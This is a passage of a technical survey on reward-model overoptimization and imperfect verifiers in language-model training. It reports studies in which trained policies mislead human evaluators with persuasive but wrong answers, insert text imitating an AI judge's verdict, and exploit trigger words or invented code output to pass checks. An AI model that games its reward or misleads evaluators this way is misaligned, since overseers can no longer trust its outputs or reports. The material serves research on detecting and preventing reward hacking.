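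Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly. More labels also helped, although proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same labels four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

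Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also leads to overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. Summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. Models with a loose KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. The smallest model overoptimized most.

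### How much more comparisons can help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence budget.

Their theory treats optimization as picking from a large pool of possible answers. Each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $pM$ serves as the effective number of comparisons for that prompt. For any policy that stays within the budget, the gain $\Delta$ over the initial policy satisfies

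$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once using the budget and once using the data.

**The budget.** The initial policy picks answers without any information about their rewards, so the reward $R$ of its answer follows the normal distribution above. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by $K$ nats. Applied to $t(R-\mu)$ for any positive number $t$, it gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

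$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still $\mu$. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best relevant answer in the data. The expected gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$, because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

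Both limits apply, so the smaller one sets the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also construct a data set and a policy that come within a constant factor of this ceiling, so a developer should set $K$ close to $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors. If $pM$ is 10,000, $K$ should be about 9 nats. In practice, $p$ is hard to know because it represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another.

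Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling slowly. Raising $pM$ from a thousand to a million lifts it from 3.90 to 5.39 standard deviations, or 38%. Squaring the effective number of comparisons raises the ceiling by at most about 41%, because doubling the logarithm multiplies its square root by 1.41.

To test the rule, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then selected among $n$ answers to each of 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and the team recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any $n$.

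For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$, and 57.1% for a straight line. The results therefore rule out fast growth much more clearly than they distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better than $\ln M$. When the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, $\ln M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

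The experiment has other limits. The team increased $M$ by adding prompts and kept 300 pairs per prompt, so the results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do. They used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer wouldn't have. They also imitated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers, without training any policies.

Neither scaling-law study measures correctness, because the "true" reward in each is a larger preference model. If that larger model scores Beth's polished but wrong 5 above the curt 6, a policy that learns to write the 5 counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

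### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both correctness and human evaluators' approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote Python programs for contest problems, which have an average of 34 tests each.

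In separate runs, the question-answering model was trained with PPO against two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, defined as the two that programs from the initial model passed most often. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators. Results on the full test suite correlated with evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

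The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The students could write and run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
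| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On those same questions, evaluators approved far more wrong outputs after training.

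The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But these programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on simple tests, the kind the model had trained to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The initial model's clearer program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

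As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the models misled evaluators much less often. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### A failed replication

In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reported serious faults in the question-answering half of this experiment. The training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. A check with GPT-4o classed 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received none of the passage. Because the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models had no means of checking its answers, training could reward only persuasion. When Chandna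 and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Training against the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but cut the passage as before, accuracy hardly improved, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't read everything either, though their paper had not mentioned this.

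The replication covered only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators. The programming result is better supported but has a similar weakness. The code for that experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. These limits probably don't explain the whole effect, because the control model, trained on the full test suite and presumably under the same limits, misled people much less.

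The remaining evidence is about weak tests. The programming policy was never trained against a model fitted to preferences. But the corrected question-answering experiment used one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes, and correctness rose.

### Later experiments with language-model judges

Newer studies use language models as judges and measure correctness on mathematics problems. Most of these judges are prompted rather than trained on comparisons, but the policy can exploit their mistakes in the same way.

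Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies with GRPO on GSM8K. A judge read each solution without the reference answer and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". The table tracks a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that started at 61% accuracy on 200 held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers the judge accepted, before → after |
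|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Answer key | 65% | – |

Better judges did less harm, but training against even the best one produced no measurable gain in accuracy, while approval rose by 12 points. In a check on 500 problems, training against the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points. The accuracy of an even smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, fell from 33% to 9% when it was trained against the smallest of these judges, though training it against the answer key didn't produce a clear gain either.

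The same thing happens with much larger models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept rising. Training on the answer key gave 77.3%. The policy had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge's verdict, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

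The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Adding a critic, played by the same model and rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and largely prevented the later decline. But the critic needed a strict word limit, because without one it learned to win by writing at length.

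Some learned rewards come close to an answer key, at least in short runs. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 GRPO steps with a judge whose confidence had been calibrated raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when training used the answer key. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.75 to +1.50 points. A longer run might have exposed weaknesses, but Wang's judges were accepting many more wrong answers within about 50 steps, so the quality of the judge probably matters as well as the length of the run.

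### A group of eight wrong answers

GRPO creates a particular problem on questions that the policy can't yet solve. In one of Wang's examples, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this solution 0.82 out of 1.

Suppose this answer is one of eight wrong answers in a group, and the other seven are clumsier and score between 0.03 and 0.30. The group's mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.23.

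| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Advantage | 2.49 | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.22 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.65 | −0.96 |
| Exact check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact check leaves the policy unchanged, but the learned score makes the most appealing wrong answer, the fluent 31, more likely. It reinforces that answer almost as strongly as an exact check would reinforce a single right answer among eight, which would have an advantage of 2.65.

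A judge that gave lower scores wouldn't necessarily help, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. If the judge gave each answer a tenth of its current score, the advantages would be the same.

Groups with no right answer are common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight answers contain no right one, compared with 17% if it solves the problem 20% of the time. A learned score therefore has the most influence on problems the policy rarely solves.

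This influence isn't always harmful. The solution that reached 31 was closer to correct than one that misread the question, and rewarding it might teach the policy to set up such problems properly.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty, or a fixed divergence budget, is the most common defence. In the example of the rare phrase, a tight budget gives most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm. The policy that maximises the verifier's score within a budget of 0.5 nats would give right answers 91% of the time and use the phrase 6% of the time. With a budget of 2.5 nats, it would use the phrase 47% of the time and be right only 53% of the time, less often than before training.

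In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty just made the policy stop moving earlier, much like ending the run sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A budget also works badly if a few wrong answers have extremely high scores, because a small change in the policy can then greatly increase its reward. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that KL penalties don't fix such heavy-tailed reward errors.

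The limit is hard to choose in practice because the score keeps rising after quality has started to fall. A developer has to find the peak in quality with something other than the score, such as a set of problems with known answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this easier for best-of-n by giving conditions under which true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. Under those conditions, if accuracy on the known problems has clearly begun to fall, sampling more answers won't bring it back.

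New comparisons can move the peak in the gold score further out. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ equal stages, and refitting the reward model to new labels before each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes the coefficients stay the same across stages. New labels also reintroduce the judges' own mistakes.

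### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another defence is to fit several reward models and distrust answers whose scores differ between them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine the scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic because they fall below the mean whenever the scores differ. The table applies these methods to three invented answers, with the variance multiplied by 0.5.

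| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.1, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Wrong, overrated by one model | 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, overrated by all three | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Both pessimistic rules reject the second answer, which the mean would have ranked above the right one. None of the rules rejects the third. Ensembles therefore help with errors that differ between models, such as those caused by too little data, but not with a bias that all the models learned from the same judges.

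Reward models fitted to the same labels often also share a pretrained model. Most ensembles vary only the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining each member separately. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports earlier findings that ensembles hold up better under optimization when their members come from separate pretraining runs. It also describes a study in which the estimated uncertainty of an ensemble with a shared pretrained model was only weakly related to its actual errors, partly because the members were so similar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

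That paper proposes a form of pessimism for best-of-n that takes less compute, because it needs only one reward model and doesn't retrain it. It borrows from curiosity-driven exploration, in which agents earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but penalizes unfamiliar answers instead. The penalty should remove some bizarre answers with inflated scores, but it could also lower the score of a correct solution that takes an unusual route. It would not penalize a familiar mistake, such as a well-explained sum with a wrong total.

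Caution early in training can also backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that policies kept close to their starting point during training on a fixed data set were later more prone to reward hacking when trained online against an ensemble of three small reward models.

A small number of known answers may work better than any of these adjustments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions, such as whether they were correct. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed late in training as the model learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Accuracy did not collapse when the evaluator had the true answer for just 1% of the prompts.

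## Which verifier errors training tolerates and which it amplifies

Training against an imperfect verifier sometimes improves a policy and sometimes ruins it, and the verifier's error rate alone doesn't predict which. The reasons are easiest to see with a verifier that either accepts an answer, for a reward of 1, or rejects it, for a reward of 0. A reward model works this way once a developer sets a cut-off score.

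### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. If the policy gets a hard problem right 5% of the time, 68% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong, because correct answers are so rare. Since GRPO makes accepted answers more likely, training might seem certain to teach the policy mistakes.

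Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show why it doesn't. Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The verifier accepts a share $q = ta + f(1-a)$ of all answers, and the standard deviation of the rewards is $s = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, a correct answer has an average advantage of $(t-q)/s$ and a wrong one has $(f-q)/s$. The gap between them is

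$$\frac{t-q}{s}-\frac{f-q}{s}=\frac{t-f}{s}=\frac{J}{s}$$

Youden's index is $J = t - f$. It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a verifier that guesses, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

To see how the gap changes accuracy, suppose the policy has only one right and one wrong answer to choose from, and a single parameter $z$ sets its chance of being right, $a = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ slightly increases the log-probability of the right answer at a rate of $1-a$ and lowers that of the wrong one at a rate of $a$. GRPO weights these effects by the advantages, so the average change in $z$ is proportional to $a(1-a)J/s$. Accuracy in turn changes by $a(1-a)$ per unit of $z$. With $\eta$ for the learning rate, accuracy therefore changes at the rate

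$$\dot a = \eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,a^2(1-a)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so accuracy rises if $J$ is positive, drifts if $J$ is zero and falls if $J$ is negative. If $a$ is zero, nothing changes, because training can't reinforce a correct answer that the policy never writes.

For the verifier above, $J$ is 0.8 and the gap is 2.31, compared with 4.59 for a perfect check. Learning is about half as fast but goes in the right direction. A typical wrong answer still loses a little probability, because the verifier rejects it nine times in ten. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, learning with the same verifier would be 80% as fast as with a perfect check, so random errors slow learning most on very hard and very easy problems.

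Rad and colleagues summarize the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that if $J$ is positive, enough training leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect check. But late in training, the policy's remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of training time under a perfect check, and only to training time itself if the verifier ever rejects correct answers. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as much training with such a verifier, compared with about three times as much with a perfect check.

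To test the prediction, Gupta and Joshi trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python and added artificial errors to the rewards. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The type of error also mattered. At $J = 0.3$, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

The formula suggests a reason. If a policy is right 20% of the time, a verifier that accepts 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones gives an advantage gap of 0.82. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones has the same $J$, but its gap is only 0.63 because it accepts more answers overall, which makes the rewards more variable.

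### Errors in one answer and errors in a whole group

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the effect of an error also depends on whether it changes those comparisons. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested this on the MBPP programming problems. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of the problem's three tests it passed. The test results for a problem form a grid with a row for each program and a column for each test. The researchers flipped some of these results during training, then scored the trained policies with the real tests. The table gives each policy's best score when the chance of a flip was 10%.

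| What a flip changes | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The whole grid | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All three tests, for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| A single result | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected the whole group did less harm, though most of these figures come from only one or two training runs. Flipping the whole grid reverses every advantage, but if that happens 10% of the time, the average advantage still has the correct sign and 80% of its true size.

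Flipping one program's results changes its rank within the group. If all 16 programs are correct, flipping the results for all of them leaves their rewards equal and the policy unchanged. Wrongly failing just one gives that program an advantage of −3.87, the same size as the positive advantage a lone success among 16 would get.

With whole-group flips, the Qwen policy's average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the noise-free result at every noise level tested up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. At 40%, its best score was 8 points lower. The smaller losses are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it covers only the variation between runs on the same 90 validation problems. The noise also changed each time a problem came up, so the verifier was not consistently wrong on any particular problem.

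Real judges make systematic errors. When a language model predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the policy's score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score peaked early and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards rose. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passing results, but a larger share of the smaller one's acceptances were wrong. There was only one run per judge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more errors from that of more exploitable ones.

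### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so the verifier's error rates change during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an exact check on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with the correct check.

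| Error in the verifier | What the policy learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | To avoid the format | Delay |
| Rejects every answer in English | Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | To give approximate answers | Plateau |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Probably to overestimate or underestimate | Worse than the two-sided version |
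| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To start with the word, then reason mostly correctly | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write code and invent its output | Collapse |

False negatives mostly delayed learning, even when the verifier rejected almost everything at first, because the policy could learn to present correct answers in a form the verifier accepted. Changing the form would not help if the verifier rejected every answer in a subject.

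False positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct number, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from. Accepting close answers on only one side of the correct number led to fewer false positives at first but worse final accuracy.

The two trigger words had very different effects. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under the correct check. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers with a given feature would earn from a perfect check. If the policy is right a share $a$ of the time overall and a share $c$ of the time when the feature is present, the conditional advantage in a large group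 is

$$C = \frac{c-a}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

Suppose one answer in ten imitates running Python, and only 10% of those are right, compared with 40% of the others. Overall accuracy is 37%, so $C$ is −0.56. A verifier that accepts every correct answer and every imitation has a false positive rate of 14% and a $J$ of 0.86. By that measure, it is better than the verifier with random errors above. But a policy that always imitates running Python earns the full reward with 10% accuracy. The verifier then accepts every answer, so $J$ falls to zero.

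The researchers tested this idea by running the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones tended to die out before they did harm. When the conditional advantage was positive, common phrases usually led to a plateau. Rare ones could spread along with correct behaviour, after which accuracy levelled off.

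When the correct check was used on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These errors were artificial, but policies also find errors that occur naturally in verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language-model judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers that the judge accepted. By contrast, false positives did not spread in the leaky MBPP test suite that Zhang studied.

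Verifiers differ widely in how easily such shortcuts get past them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures the share of wrong answers that three kinds of verifier catch. Public tests caught 82% to 91% of faulty programs, and constraint checks caught 35% to 56% of wrong answers to logic puzzles. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Although it rejected few correct answers, its $J$ was only about 0.1. The paper warns that training on the answers a partial check accepts directly rewards any shortcut that gets past the check.

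### Why studies disagree about noise

Claims about how much noise training can tolerate differ widely. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a Qwen model still learned well with 40% of its rewards flipped. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level of wrong labels. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, saw losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points. The table compares some of the results. Its figures for Lv and colleagues are those reported by Gupta and Joshi.

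| Study | Error | Policy and task | Loss compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards flipped on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 3.8 points |
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards flipped on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Collapse |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Random, 10% false positives and 20% false negatives | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 1.8 points |
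| El Mansouri and colleagues | The same | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 12.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | All answer keys wrong | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 9.0 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of answer keys | Five larger models, database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

Part of the disagreement comes from using "noise" for both random and systematic errors. Random errors average out over repeated attempts at a question, but a wrong answer key makes the same error every time. Suppose the correct answer to the question about Beth's cookies is 6, but the key lists 5. If the policy answers 6 in 50% of attempts, 5 in 30% and something else in the rest, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.6 on this question. If the keys to nine other questions are right, the average $J$ over all ten is 0.84, but training on Beth's question still pushes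 the policy towards 5.

The wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment were especially easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes. The model received 149% more reward on them than on correct keys. The average drop in score across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

Those keys came from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported large gains from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect labels. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of these labels were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the label gave the same answer in another notation. Training on only the incorrect labels worked about as well as rewarding any answer in the required box, so much of the remaining gain may have come from formatting.

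Shao and colleagues also assigned rewards at random, which makes $J$ zero. The same model still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. They attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's cap on each update. If a word's probability can rise by at most 20%, a word at 0.01 stops at 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Training on random rewards can therefore strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit in this model was reasoning in code without running it, and its frequency rose from 65% to over 90%.

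This habit helped Qwen2.5-Math, but a similar one ruined the arithmetic policies trained by Egashira and colleagues. So whether it helps to amplify a habit depends on the model and the task. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

The cause of the Qwen gains is still disputed. Gupta and Joshi report evidence that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to the prompt's format, so leaving out the usual instruction to box the answer can shift the starting score.

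*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included a mathematics instruction, so the prompt can bring out useful behaviour even when the reward carries no information. Improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that training tolerates a verifier's errors. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

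The training set-up also matters. "Rate, not fate" assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which the policy settles. If $a_0$ is the starting accuracy and β is the weight of the penalty, then

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}=\ln\frac{a_0}{1-a_0}+\frac{J}{\beta s}$$

For a policy that starts at 20% accuracy, with the penalty weight β set to 1, training with a perfect check raises accuracy to 68%, and training with the verifier with rates of 90% and 10% raises it to 55%. With β at 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, both figures are above 99.9%. At that weight, too little training probably accounts for more of the lost accuracy than the penalty does.

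More computation may not make up for verifier errors if it is used for more answers per prompt rather than more updates. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that small Qwen models trained with artificial verifier errors still did worse than those trained without them, even with many more answers per prompt. Extra answers mainly reduce chance variation in each update, whereas according to the theory, noisy training needs more updates.

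### When a cheap verifier is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) compared real verifiers on medical, legal and financial questions. Language-model judges scored answers against written criteria, and the researchers measured each judge's agreement with three expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The same three models then scored the trained policies.

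Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average 1 point below the best policy in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the expensive models, but the team never trained a policy with those models.

Agreement helped identify very weak judges but did not reliably pick the best one. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same agreement score, about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the stronger policies, while policies trained with Qwen3 8B ended below their starting point. The researchers did not establish why.

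These results don't show that cheap judges preserve correctness. Both agreement and success were measured against the expensive models' judgments, so a policy could score well by exploiting a bias that all the judges shared. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse and those with at least 92% improved it. Accuracy is therefore a rough guide to how useful a judge is for training, but even an accurate judge may make errors that a policy can exploit.

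### What reward corrections can fix

If a developer knows the error rates and the errors are random, a simple formula makes the reward correct on average. It replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-f}{J}$$

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, correcting the reward for these rates gives an accepted answer 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, the correction makes every update 1.25 times larger, which is much like raising the learning rate. The larger updates can help when training is short or a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but an accepted wrong answer still gets the same reward as an accepted correct one.

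*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this "backward" correction for language-model training, along with a "forward" one that needs only the false negative rate. A developer can estimate that rate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected certain formats. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang found no consistent benefit when answer keys were persistently wrong, even when they supplied the true error rates.

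El Mansouri and colleagues tested their version with two real reward models, whose scores they converted into yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows the results on GSM8K for a policy with about 1 billion parameters.

| Reward model | False positive rate | True positive rate | J | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 21.6% | 67.6% | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
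| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 60.8% | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The correction helped with both, but the reward model with the higher $J$ trained the worse policy. The order was the same for a second policy, though the difference was smaller. This may be partly because the team measured the error rates using wrong answers made by changing numbers in correct solutions, which may be easier to catch than a policy's own mistakes.

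### Verifiers trained on preferences

A reward model fitted to preferences makes largely systematic errors. They depend on features that judges liked, such as length, polish and a plausible explanation, and a policy can learn to produce all of these. The result for random errors therefore doesn't apply to such a verifier, even if its average $J$ is well above zero.

RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, shows that average accuracy can hide large differences between styles. For a yes-or-no verifier, pairwise accuracy is $(1+J)/2$ if ties count as half correct. Solving for $J$ using a reward model's pairwise accuracy gives a rough equivalent. The table lists this value for the mathematics results of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the original test.

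| Style of the wrong answer | Pairwise accuracy | Equivalent J |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer than the right one | 87.6% | 0.75 |
| The same | 65.9% | 0.32 |
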